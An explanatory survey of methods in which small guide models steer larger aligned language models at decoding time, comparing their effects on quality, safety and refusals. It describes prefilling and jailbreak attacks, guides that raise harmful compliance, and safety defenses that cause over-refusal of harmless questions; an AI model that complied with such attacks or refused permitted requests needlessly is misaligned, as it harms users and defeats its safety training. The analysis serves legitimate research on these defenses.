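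The second reading fits the results better. On a reward model used as an additional judge, Zephyr's offsets raised Llama-2-70b-chat's score only from 1.902 to 1.905, while Tülu's offsets raised it to 2.370 at a strength of 1, which is the same under either reading. Guidance at four times full strength would presumably have changed the responses more than Zephyr's offsets did. If the strength was instead a quarter, the weakest setting tried was the best one, and the target still did slightly better with no offsets.

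Offsets can help more when the target lacks the training the guide supplies. *LLMdoctor* (2026) reports results for Tülu 2 models that had learned from example answers but had no preference training, so they were only partly aligned. A 7-billion-parameter guide working token by token raised the 70-billion-parameter version's win rate to 82.5% against a fixed 7-billion-parameter opponent, compared with 82.0% for full preference training of the large model. The guide was a tenth of the target's size but not necessarily worse at judging responses.

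Zhou and colleagues did not measure safety, and a win rate might not show whether a guide made the chat models refuse more harmless requests or comply with more harmful ones. Some of the gain on Llama-2-70b-chat might have come from fewer needless refusals, since that model refused many of the safe questions in XSTest. A guide that ranks refusals low for harmless questions might also rank them low for harmful ones.

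### Why choosing among drafts limits the damage

Take the harmless question from the previous section, which an aligned target refuses 8.4% of the time. Suppose the guide is as bad as it could be on this question and always ranks a refusal above an answer. The user then gets a refusal whenever at least one of the N drafts is a refusal, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.084)^N

The refusal rate is 30% with 4 drafts and 75% with 16. The full-strength offset in the earlier example produced refusals 46% of the time, so choosing among drafts is gentler only when the number of drafts is small. The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests. A target that complies 5% of the time would comply 56% of the time if a guide picked the most compliant of 16 drafts.

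Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as it was without guidance, so the KL divergence from the unguided target can't exceed log N, or about 1.4 nats for 4 drafts. Adding an offset to the target's scores doesn't impose this limit.

Chunk-level search has a looser limit because the guide chooses again in every round. If it keeps one of four drafts (K = 4) each time, each chunk can become up to four times as likely, and a ten-chunk response up to about a million times as likely. Zhou and colleagues warn that more candidates and shorter chunks increase both the drift from the target and the risk of over-optimizing the guide's score. The target still writes each chunk as a continuation of its own text, so the response should at least stay fluent.

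Noise in the guide's scores also does less harm when the guide chooses among drafts. If the scores were random, the guide would be picking a draft at random, so the responses would be no worse on average than the target's usual ones. The only loss would be the extra computation. But adding random offsets to the target's scores would raise the probability of tokens that the target had correctly made unlikely. A guide that selects drafts lowers the quality of the target's responses only if it ranks drafts worse than chance on at least some kinds of request.

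This protection depends on treating the drafts equally. Zhu and colleagues studied a guide with only 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects the target's candidate tokens one at a time. Its decisions were close to random on most tokens. Because the software moves on to less probable candidates after a rejection, random rejections push the target away from its most probable tokens.

When about half of the checks were skipped, a judge preferred the responses overall, by a net margin of up to 15.6 percentage points on safety tests and 12.0 on general requests. But on one safety test with Mistral-7B-v0.1, the version with fewer checks was ahead by 28.3 points on helpfulness and behind by 11.6 on harmlessness. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) likewise found that steering fewer tokens often worked best when the guide was much smaller than the target. It is unclear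 whether the targets in either paper were already aligned. The guides were smaller than the targets, but not necessarily weaker at judging safety.

The protection disappears if the guide writes part of the response. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small aligned model writes the first few tokens and a large untuned model continues. An untuned target often needs such a start. With an aligned target, the small model would decide whether to answer or refuse, and an opening of "I'm sorry" would reach the user even if the target would never have drafted it.

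### When the guide ranks drafts badly

*W2S-AlignTree* includes a simple account of ranking errors. If the small and large models are similar enough in how tuning changes them, the guide's score for a response y is

s(y) = a · r(y) + e(y)

where r is the response's true quality, a is a positive constant and e is the guide's error. The guide puts two drafts in the wrong order when the difference between their errors favors the worse draft by more than a times the difference in quality. An aligned target's drafts are probably closer in quality than an untuned model's, because most of the bad ones are already gone. If so, an error that would be harmless with an untuned target could reverse the order with an aligned one.

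The method itself is a Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Chunk-level search discards a draft for good once its score falls behind, whereas tree search keeps all the branches and can return to them:

1. The software follows the most promising branch from the prompt. It weighs the guide's score against a bonus for branches that it has seldom visited, which is larger where the target is uncertain.
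2. The target extends that branch with several new chunks, each starting from a different one of its more probable tokens.
3. The small pair scores the new text, and the software passes the best score back up the branch.
4. After a set number of rounds, the pair scores the most promising complete responses again and the software returns the best.

One test was summarizing Reddit posts, with a guide built from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. A separate reward model graded the summaries, and higher scores were better. The guide alone scored 0.12, far below the three aligned targets.

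| Summarization score | Alone | Best-of-16 | Chunk-level search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

The first row shows the clearest interference in this group of experiments. The target was already aligned, the guide was much weaker at the task, and two methods of choosing among the target's own drafts made its summaries worse. Scores varied by no more than about 0.05 between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline. However, the grader agreed with the human preference in only 72% of validation comparisons.

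The same guide improved the other two targets, which started with lower scores and so had more room to improve. It also improved Llama-2-7b-chat under tree search, so the guide's scores did contain useful information about that model's drafts. The comparison somewhat favors tree search, because its reported score was the best from several settings, while chunk-level search used one fixed setting.

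Another test used general instructions and off-the-shelf guides. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair as the guide, a reward model called UltraRM gave these scores:

| Instruction-following score | Alone | Best-of-N | Chunk-level search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.12 | −0.04 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3.45 | −3.37 | −3.38 | −3.28 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | −4.29 | −4.24 | −6.88 | −3.81 |
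| Tülu 2 7B with preference training | −5.80 | −5.16 | −7.74 | −5.00 |

All four targets had been through instruction and preference training. The guide alone scored −5.73, below the first three targets and about level with Tülu. Chunk-level search made Llama-2-7b-chat and Tülu considerably worse, and best-of-N did the same to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Differences of less than a point could easily be noise, since Tülu's unguided score on the same grader was −4.80 in one part of the paper and −5.80 in another. The unguided responses here are also labeled "greedy", meaning the target always took its most probable token. The drafts were sampled randomly, so some of the loss may be due to that difference rather than to the guide.

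A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 pair did better than the Qwen pair, raising the UltraRM scores of all four targets with both chunk-level search and tree search. The Llama guide scored lower than the Qwen guide on its own (−6.13 against −5.73), but the gap between the tuned and untuned models was 3.9 points for Llama and only 1.6 for Qwen. The Qwen pair therefore probably gave a weaker signal that was more affected by errors.

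## A small safety model guiding Llama-2-13B-chat

The methods described so far apply the same rule to every request, whether or not the guide and the target agree. Wang, Zhu and Cheng's *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* changes the rule partway through a response if the two models start to disagree. Their main target, Llama-2-13b-chat, was already aligned but vulnerable to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the response.

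Wang and colleagues tested this with 330 harmful requests, each followed by the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. With 20 tokens, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Deep safety alignment is the ability to recover from such an opening. Wang's team trained the guide, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, to have this ability and left the target's parameters unchanged.

### Mixing the models at a fixed strength

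They started from an existing method called SafeDecoding, which steers a model with a copy of itself that has had extra safety training. The simplest adaptation puts TinyLlama in place of the copy. At each step, the software takes the top k tokens from each model and raises k until the two lists share enough tokens, ten in these experiments. It then scores the shared tokens with

F(x) = P_target(x) + α · (P_guide(x) − P_target(x))

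At a guidance strength α of 1, the scores are the guide's probabilities. Unlike in proxy tuning, none of the small model's old mistakes cancel, so the guide's arithmetic errors enter the mixture along with its refusals.

No single guidance strength α worked, because raising α severely lowered the target's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a low α left the target open to prefilling attacks. Wang and colleagues blame the difference in ability between the two models for both this problem and the over-refusal they describe.

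An invented example shows how the damage happens. Suppose the next token in a calculation should be "7". The target gives "7" a probability of 0.90 and "2" a probability of 0.02, while the guide gives them 0.10 and 0.70. At a strength of 0.3, "7" scores 0.66 and "2" scores 0.22, so the right digit still ranks first. At 0.8, "7" drops to 0.26 and "2" rises to 0.56, so the wrong digit ranks first.

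If the software always picks the top-scoring token, a guide at a strength of 0.3 can't change the target's choice when the target gives its top token a probability more than 0.43 above the alternative's. At a strength of 0.8, the guide changes the choice whenever it gives another token a probability more than 0.25 above that of the target's top token, even if the target gives its top token a probability of 1.

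### Speculative sampling

The method gets its name from a technique for speeding up large models. A large model can check several drafted tokens in about the time it needs to write one, so a small model does the drafting:

1. The small model drafts a few tokens, three in this case.
2. The large model scores all of them in one pass.
3. The software goes through the draft in order and keeps each token until one fails the check.
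4. It replaces the failed token, throws away the rest of the draft, and starts again.

The standard check accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, P_target(x) / P_draft(x))

If the token fails the check, the software draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the draft model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70 and the target gives it 0.05. The check accepts a drafted "Sorry" one time in fourteen, so the word appears with a probability of 0.05, as if the target had written alone. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that this holds for every token. Accepted drafts contribute the smaller of the token's two probabilities, and replacements add whatever is needed to reach the target's.

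TinyLlama saves time by drafting tokens, but its predictions also affect the response because Wang and colleagues check the draft against the mixture F instead of the target. Their software always takes the mixture's top-scoring token, so it accepts a drafted token only if the two match.

### The match ratio

The share of drafted tokens that pass measures how well the guide agrees with the mixture. Wang and colleagues divide the response into blocks of b tokens and calculate a match ratio for each block i:

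β_i = (1/b) · Σ I(n)

The sum runs over the tokens in the block. I(n) is 1 if the guide drafted token n and the mixture accepted it, and 0 otherwise. Blocks have seven tokens and the threshold starts at 0.6, so at least five tokens must match for a block to pass.

The idea is that both models will answer a harmless request, so their words should mostly match. Under a prefilling attack, the target tends to continue the harmful answer while the guide tries to refuse. A low ratio therefore counts as a sign of danger, and the software gives the guide more influence. (The printed pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

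### Intersection for usefulness, union for safety

Every response begins in the usefulness mode. In this mode, the software chooses from the intersection, which is the set of tokens that both models rank highly, and uses a strength of 0.3 for the Llama 2 targets. The intersection can leave out a good token just because the small model didn't rank it highly. To prevent this, the software uses the target's top ten tokens instead if the intersection contains none of the target's top few.

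This fallback only partly protects the target. The algorithm keeps using the intersection if it contains even one of the target's top few tokens, even when the target's first choice is missing. When the fallback applies, the algorithm still mixes in the guide's probabilities at the usual strength.

If the match ratio is too low, the software switches to the safety mode. It then chooses from the union of the two models' top-ten lists, so it can pick a refusal that the target ranks very low. The strength rises to 0.8, or to 2 for Vicuna-7b, a less secure target. At a strength of 2, the target's preference for a token counts against that token.

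The threshold falls by 0.1 after each block in which the mode stays the same, because the two models agree more as the text gets longer. It returns to 0.6 after a switch. After six blocks in the usefulness mode, or 42 tokens, the threshold reaches zero and a switch to safety becomes practically impossible.

These settings probably explain much of how the method treats harmless requests. The first seven tokens, which largely decide whether a model answers or refuses, always come from the usefulness mode. If the target is clearly more likely to answer than refuse, it will usually begin answering regardless of the guide. The guide can still cause a refusal later, since it was trained to refuse after an answer has started.

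### Safety, helpfulness and mathematics

The table gives results for 20-token prefilling attacks. "Retrained" means that Wang and colleagues gave the target itself the deep safety training, and "switching" is their method.

| Target | Method | Attack success (%) | Helpfulness (1–5) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Alone | 32.4 | 4.40 | 32.3 |
| | SafeDecoding | 30.6 | 4.16 | 31.5 |
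| | Switching | 5.5 | 4.36 | 26.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Alone | 34.2 | 4.15 | 15.9 |
| | SafeDecoding | 34.6 | 3.87 | 14.6 |
| | Retrained | 4.5 | 4.00 | 11.6 |
| | Switching | 5.8 | 4.08 | 13.7 |
| Vicuna-7b | Alone | 68.8 | 4.12 | 24.6 |
| | SafeDecoding | 68.8 | 3.95 | 15.5 |
| | Retrained | 26.7 | 3.95 | 11.0 |
| | Switching | 10.3 | 3.98 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alone | 49.8 | 4.23 | 81.8 |
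| | Retrained | 1.5 | 3.44 | 10.3 |
| | Switching | 5.9 | 3.93 | 75.2 |

The three Llama targets were already aligned. Vicuna had learned to chat but had much weaker safety behavior. The last target doesn't share TinyLlama's vocabulary, so Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct guided it instead.

The guide's one strength is safety, and it clearly made Llama-2-13b-chat safer. The attack success rate fell from 32.4% to 5.5%, with similar results for 10 and 40 tokens. SafeDecoding barely helped because its safety-trained copy lacked deep alignment. The switching method also cut the time per token by 29% for this target.

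The guide interfered with Llama-2-13b-chat's mathematics, lowering its score by 5.8 points, although Wang and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as largely intact. They calculated the score with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with a reference text, so it may not exactly match the share of problems solved. If it does, the guide spoiled at least 58 answers in every 1,000. TinyLlama was clearly the weaker model on this measure.

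Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 6.6 points. Its guide was also weaker at mathematics, scoring 41% to the target's 82% when Zhang and colleagues tested both on a sample of these problems. But retraining the target did far more damage, cutting its score from 81.8% to 10.3%. A weak guide may therefore be a less harmful way to add this safety property than retraining.

Llama-2-13b-chat had little room to improve against other kinds of attack, because the most successful one worked only 4% of the time without a guide. On Vicuna, the guide cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 80% to 18%, but SafeDecoding cut it to 4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style.

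They measured over-refusal only on Llama-2-7b-chat, using the safe questions in XSTest.

| Llama-2-7b-chat | Refusals, model as judge (%) | Refusals, text matching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| Switching | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4 | 65.6 |
| Retrained | 29.6 | 49.2 |

On 250 questions, the switching method added a net two refusals by the first count and nine by the second. That is a good result, but the target already refused at least 50 of the questions, so the guide could add refusals on at most 200. The comparison also omits the fixed-strength version, so it is unclear how much over-refusal the switching removed.

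### Is disagreement a sign of danger?

The match ratio can also fall because the guide is bad at the task. Wang and colleagues compared average ratios for Llama-2-13b-chat on mathematics problems and on prefilling attacks, and found them clearly lower on the attacks, especially near the start of the response. TinyLlama's weakness at mathematics makes this stronger support for their assumption, since it still agreed with the mixture more often on those problems than under attack. This may be because most of the words in a solution are easy to predict.

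Averages don't show how often a single harmless response falls below the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token independently has an 80% chance of matching on harmless requests and a 50% chance on attacks. The first block would fail for 77% of attacks and 15% of harmless requests. If 10 requests in 1,000 are attacks, the software would put about 8 attacks and 147 harmless requests into the safety mode. Each of those harmless responses would get at least seven tokens at a strength of 0.8, which is enough to make a calculation wrong.

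Mathematics problems are also an easy harmless case, because nothing in them should lead either model to refuse. A safety-trained guide is more likely to differ from its target on harmless questions that look dangerous. Llama-2-7b-chat may have hidden this problem by refusing many of those questions itself.

The effect can be large on a newer target. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defenses on Qwen3-32B, which was already aligned and refused only 1% of the safe XSTest questions. One defense was *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method designed around an auxiliary model with 1 billion parameters that steers the target throughout the response. It cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 65% to 22%, but raised over-refusal from 1% to 42%. The target's score on a school mathematics test fell only from 98% to 95%, so that test would have given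 little warning of the over-refusal. The results don't include the small model's own refusal rate, but the target had plainly been right to answer most of the questions it now refused.

The same method had almost no effect on a 70-billion-parameter target model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Over-refusal stayed at 3% and attack success rose from 51% to 53%.

Models can disagree for other harmless reasons. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a target model stops its draft model from matching it. If Wang and colleagues are right about Vicuna, a difference in style can also cause a mismatch.

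The ratio also depends on the guidance strength, because stronger guidance pulls the mixture towards the guide's choices and more of the guide's drafts pass. When Wang and colleagues raised the strength in the usefulness mode from 0.3 to 0.6 on Llama-2-7b-chat, the success rate of prefilling attacks rose from about 5% to 8.2%. They suggest that the higher ratio kept some harmful requests out of the safety mode. Because guidance itself raises the ratio, a high ratio once the safety mode is on is poor evidence that the target now agrees with the guide.

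Even when disagreement does signal an attack, the guide may be the less safe model. Zhang and colleagues paired Qwen3-8B, which resisted 90% of the jailbreak prompts in their test, with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model that resisted only 20%. Ordinary speculative decoding made the pair 1.8 times as fast on mathematics but only 1.05 times as fast on the jailbreak prompts, which suggests that Qwen3-8B accepted far fewer drafts under attack. Low agreement did coincide with attacks here, but giving the small model more influence would have favored the model that complied more often. Wang and colleagues' rule therefore works only if the guide is already known to be the safer model against the attack in question.

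A false alarm does less harm if the reaction to it is mild. Xu and colleagues gave the target model a small classifier that judges safety from the model's internal state. When they ended the response at every alarm, Qwen3-32B refused 73% of the safe questions. When the software instead went back a step, added a reminder to check for harm and chose the safest of 20 new continuations, the model refused 10%, and attacks succeeded 7% of the time.

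### When the target checks every token

In ordinary speculative decoding, the small draft model in theory affects the speed but not the answer. Kadadekar tested this on safety questions in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), using software that always took the most probable token. The core experiment had 16,783 samples, and an expansion added 48,072. Of these, 4,006 came from a 70-billion-parameter target that Kadadekar didn't run alone, so those samples can't be used to tell whether the draft model changed anything.

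For the most demanding test, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, which lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 93% to 2% when it ran alone. The target, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was already aligned and refused 79%. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical whether the target was paired with the draft model from before this training or after it, and the refusal rate stayed at 79%.

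Rounding errors caused small differences from the target running alone. In one part of the core experiment, 267 of 2,859 outputs differed, and an automatic classifier scored the safety of 10 of those differently. Xu and colleagues also found little change with larger targets. Ordinary speculative decoding left Qwen3-32B's attack success rate at 65% and its over-refusal rate at 1%.

The protection depends on an exact check, but some systems accept drafts that are only close to what the target would have written, because this is faster. Zhang and colleagues tested six such methods on the already aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a 1-billion-parameter draft model that was weaker at both mathematics and resisting attacks. When their averages are converted back to raw scores, jailbreak success rose from 8.5% for the target alone to about 34%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 82% to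 about 79%. Some of the rise in jailbreak success may be noise, since it was about 16% even with the exact check, which in theory should have changed nothing.

*Beyond the Target* (2026) trains a separate model to choose between the draft model's token and the target model's whenever they differ. This could let a small model correct a larger one, but the output is no longer guaranteed to be what the target model would produce on its own.

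Most of the damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments came from the first few tokens. When they applied the exact check to the first four tokens and the looser one to the rest, the Llama pair resisted jailbreaks about as well as the target alone, with almost no loss of speed.

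## Guiding only where the large model is unsure

A guide that acts on every token can spoil tokens that the target would have got right alone. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) proposed using the guide only where the target is unsure of the next token. All its targets were untuned, so its results mainly show what a guide can add to a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

### How Nudging works

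Nudging builds on evidence that alignment training changes relatively few tokens. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared untuned models with their aligned versions and found that both usually rank the same token first. The differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and mattered most early in the response.

Fei and colleagues then checked whether an untuned model's probabilities can be used to predict where these differences occur. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token ranked below third for the untuned model. For Llama-2-70b on school mathematics, the two versions disagreed more than 90% of the time when the untuned model gave its top token a probability below 0.1. That probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related ones.

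The method works as follows:

1. The target writes as usual while its top token has a probability of at least γ, which Fei and colleagues usually set to 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the top probability falls below γ, the guide writes a short continuation of the text so far.
3. The software inserts the first word of that continuation and hands control back to the target.
4. If the guide's continuation reaches the end of the response, the software uses all of it and stops.

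The guide supplies whole words because the target can turn a fragment into a different word. When the guide supplied only the token "Sure", Llama 2 targets tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Using whole words also allows the guide and target to have different vocabularies. In most tests the guide supplied about 10% of the tokens, and an optimized version took about 15% longer than running the target alone.

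Nudging limits how often the guide intervenes, but not how far each intervention can depart from the target's own predictions. When the guide intervenes, Nudging inserts its word even if the target gave that word almost no probability.

### Gains and losses on untuned targets

Fei and colleagues claim that a guide 7 to 14 times smaller than the target can make the target perform as well as its aligned version. Average scores over 11 standard tests broadly support this.

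| Average score (%) | Guide alone | Untuned target alone | Target, nudged | Target's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B guiding 70B | 42.5 | 33.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2B guiding 27B | 55.7 | 12.4 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 1B guiding 7B | 31.3 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Each guide outscored its target on average, so by this measure no guide was the weaker model. The targets were also at a disadvantage because the prompts gave instructions but no examples. The untuned Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the school mathematics problems alone and 74.6% with nudging. When *Well Begun is Half Done* gave the same model four worked examples, it solved 82.6% without a guide. The two papers used different prompts and scoring, but the size of the difference suggests that the guide mostly helped the target understand the task and answer in a usable form, which an aligned target can already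 do.

The guide sometimes made the untuned target worse on tasks where the target alone did better than the guide. Llama-2-70b fell from 78.3% to 75.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which its guide scored 54.1%. The OLMo target fell from 15.2% to 6.0% on questions about dates, close to its guide's 4.3%. In a separate test with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter guide lowered the untuned 70-billion-parameter model's ARC score from 89.6% to 84.3%.

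Llama 3 also showed the opposite problem, with the larger model lowering the smaller one's score. On school mathematics, the smaller guide scored 73.3% alone and the larger, untuned target scored 39.7%, but together they scored 68.5%. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the extra training in mathematics and reasoning that Llama 3's developers gave its instruction-tuned versions.

One of their examples shows how a single word can spoil a response. The request was for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The untuned Llama-2-70b attempted this, writing "You are a young, yummy, yogic" before it began to repeat itself. The nudged version wrote that it would produce such a sentence, then produced "You are a helpful assistant." Fei and colleagues conclude that a guide should correct the target's shortcomings "rather than interfere with strengths it already possesses."

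### Intervention rate as a warning sign

Gan and colleagues tested Nudging more widely, with nine models and six benchmarks. They paired three guides of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with three untuned targets of 8 to 9 billion, using one guide and one target from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The results depended heavily on the pair. On school mathematics, for example, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 11% alone, 59% with the Gemma guide and 27% with the Qwen guide.

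Pairs with a higher intervention rate, which is the share of tokens that come from the guide, tended to score lower. The correlation was statistically significant on the school mathematics, TruthfulQA and XSTest benchmarks. Performance was generally worse when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest measuring the rate on a small sample of questions to find unsuitable pairs before running a full evaluation.

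They treat frequent intervention as a reason to trust the guide less, whereas the software in the previous section gave the guide more influence when the match ratio was low. Frequent intervention and a low match ratio can both occur when the models would write different things, and neither shows which model is right.

Gan and colleagues also tested whether some pairs did badly because the guide and target favored different words. They measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the target's 50 most probable tokens, and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark (−0.25 to 0.05). With only nine pairs, however, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.67 to be significant. A strong link is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

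Interference was clearest on TruthfulQA with Gemma-2-9B as the target. All three guides were weaker than the target on this test and lowered its score.

| Guide for the untuned Gemma-2-9B | Guide alone (%) | Target alone (%) | Target, nudged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48 | 58 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50 | 58 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 46 | 58 | 43 |

These scores come from 100 questions, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 18-point loss with the Qwen guide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller losses are less certain. On the full test, the nudged target scored 44% with the Qwen guide and 48% with the Llama guide, but Gan and colleagues don't give an unguided score for comparison.

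### Does frequent intervention cause the damage?

Gan and colleagues think that bad guidance makes the guide intervene more often. In their illustration, the guide inserts a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus sign. The target must then continue from a mistake, becomes unsure, and triggers more interventions. The guide ends up supplying 28% of the tokens, compared with 12% when the guidance is reliable. They see the high rate as a result of bad guidance rather than the cause of the poor score.

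The correlation could also have other causes. A hard question can make the target both unsure and wrong, whichever guide it has. The Qwen guide may account for much of the pattern, since its pairings with the Llama and Gemma targets had intervention rates of 22% to 34%. With only three guides, one poor guide can produce a correlation across all nine pairs.

Varying the intervention rate within a single pair separates these explanations better. Fei and colleagues did this by raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which increased the guide's share of the tokens. Scores were fairly stable for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. If intervention were harmful in itself, they should have fallen steadily over that range.

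Gan and colleagues tried the reverse, rejecting all further guidance once the guide's share of the tokens passed 15%. On school mathematics, this cap lowered the score of the Qwen guide and Gemma target from 54% to 46%. The other three pairs lost between 2 and 9 points. These losses are small for a test of 100 questions, but all four pairs scored lower with the cap.

The largest loss, from 67% to 58%, was for the Llama guide and Gemma target, even though that guide supplied only about 10% of the tokens on average. The loss probably occurred because the guide intervenes mostly at the beginning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) nudged the untuned Llama-3-70B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that most of the interventions came early in the response. If the guide supplies two of the first ten tokens, its share is already 20%, and the cap blocks it from intervening early in the response, when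 an untuned target needs it most.

A stricter filter accepted the guide's word only if the word was among the target's own leading candidates and the guide was more confident than the target. With the Gemma guide and target, this lowered the TruthfulQA score from 43% to 28%. The target scored 58% with no guide, so rejecting some of the guidance moved the score even further from the unguided result. Perhaps a response that switches between two models' approaches can be worse than one that follows either of them, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

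### Blending the two models' predictions

Gan and colleagues' own remedy is called BlendIn. Like Nudging, it consults the guide only when the target's top probability is below 0.4. Instead of inserting the guide's word, it mixes the two models' probabilities as Wang, Zhu and Cheng did with their safety guide, giving the guide's a weight of α and the target's a weight of 1 − α. The difference is that BlendIn recalculates α for each uncertain token:

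α = p_guide / (p_target + p_guide) + 0.1 · P_target(t)

Here p_guide and p_target are each model's probability for its own top token, and t is the guide's top token. The first term gives more weight to the more confident model. The second adds a small bonus if t is also plausible under the target. The software limits α to between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest blended probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next token should be a minus sign. The target gives the minus sign a probability of 0.35 and the plus sign 0.25, while the guide gives the minus sign 0.30 and the plus sign 0.36. Nudging would insert the plus sign. With BlendIn, α is 0.36/0.71 + 0.025, or about 0.53. The blended probabilities are then 0.323 for the minus sign and 0.309 for the plus sign, so BlendIn narrowly keeps the target's correct choice.

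The result changes if the guide is more confident in its mistake. Suppose it gives plus a probability of 0.60 and minus 0.20. Then α rises to 0.66, and the blended probabilities are 0.48 for plus and only 0.25 for minus. Because BlendIn acts only when the target's top probability is below 0.4, any guide with a top probability above 0.4 gets more than half the weight. The method therefore protects against a guide's low-confidence mistakes but not its high-confidence ones, and small models' confidence is not always reliable.

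On the 100-question samples, BlendIn mostly matched or slightly beat Nudging. With a Qwen guide and a Llama target, it scored 31% on school mathematics, compared with 27% for Nudging. With a Gemma guide and a Llama target, it scored 50% on TruthfulQA, compared with 45%. The claimed improvement of "up to 50%" is a rise from 10% to 15% on XSTest, a difference of five questions. On the full test sets, the two methods scored almost the same.

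| Nudging → BlendIn, full test sets (%) | School mathematics | TruthfulQA | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 29 → 29 | 46 → 47 | 52 → 54 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 50 → 50 | 44 → 44 | 47 → 48 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 59 → 59 | 48 → 48 | 90 → 90 |

Six of the nine comparisons show no change, and the changes in the other three are well within the margins of error. BlendIn also failed to undo the interference on TruthfulQA. On the 100-question sample, Gemma-2-9B scored 42% to 49% with BlendIn, depending on the guide, which is 9 to 16 points below its score without a guide.

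Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. When Qwen guided Llama on school mathematics, BlendIn scored 31% on the sample and 29% on the full test, an ordinary difference between samples. But BlendIn scored 12% in a separate test of the settings, which also used the full set and the same defaults. The corresponding TruthfulQA scores are 47% and 30%. If the lower figures are right, BlendIn did much worse than Nudging for this pair.

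The XSTest figures differ even more. With Nudging, the Qwen guide and Llama target scored 3% on the sample and 52% on the full test, while the Llama guide and Gemma target scored 10% and 90%. Sampling error with 100 questions can't explain gaps that large, so the two sets of results probably used different scoring. In the sample results, the targets' properly aligned versions scored only about 15%, while two of the small guides scored 94% and 96%.

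The margins of error on the full test imply that it had about 250 questions, the number of harmless questions in XSTest. The higher scores may therefore mean that the model answered more harmless questions, but Gan and colleagues describe the test as a set of adversarial safety prompts. Because it is unclear what the scores measure, they don't show whether guidance caused needless refusals, and the correlation between intervention rate and XSTest performance is also doubtful.

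### When the guide writes only the opening

Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the method in *Well Begun is Half Done*, also uses the target's confidence, but as the signal to stop guiding. A small aligned model drafts up to 512 tokens, and the target calculates the probability it would have given each one. The method keeps the draft up to the first point where the geometric mean of those probabilities over six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8, and the target writes the rest.

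In these experiments, Pilot-3B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra preference training, guided three untuned models: Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 2–4% to 20–24%.

The side effects on mathematics and programming are more relevant to interference. Preference training had lowered Pilot-3B's own scores on both, so its guidance could have passed that weakness to the large model.

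| Untuned target | Mathematics, alone (%) | Mathematics, guided (%) | Programming, alone (%) | Programming, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.6 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

None of the scores fell. Pilot-3B was weaker than all three targets on the mathematics test, where it scored 77.3%. The programming gains were only two to five problems out of 164, too few to show a real improvement. The mathematics result is more informative than those for Nudging because the prompts included worked examples, so the targets had high scores that guidance could have lowered.

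This is probably because the guide handed over sooner on mathematics problems than on general requests, so the target did most of the reasoning. Pilot-3B, a guide much better at mathematics, also had surprisingly little influence, raising the untuned Gemma-2-2B's score only from 33.6% to 39.1%. *Well Begun is Half Done* still advises against a very weak guide, since a nonsensical opening would mislead the target.

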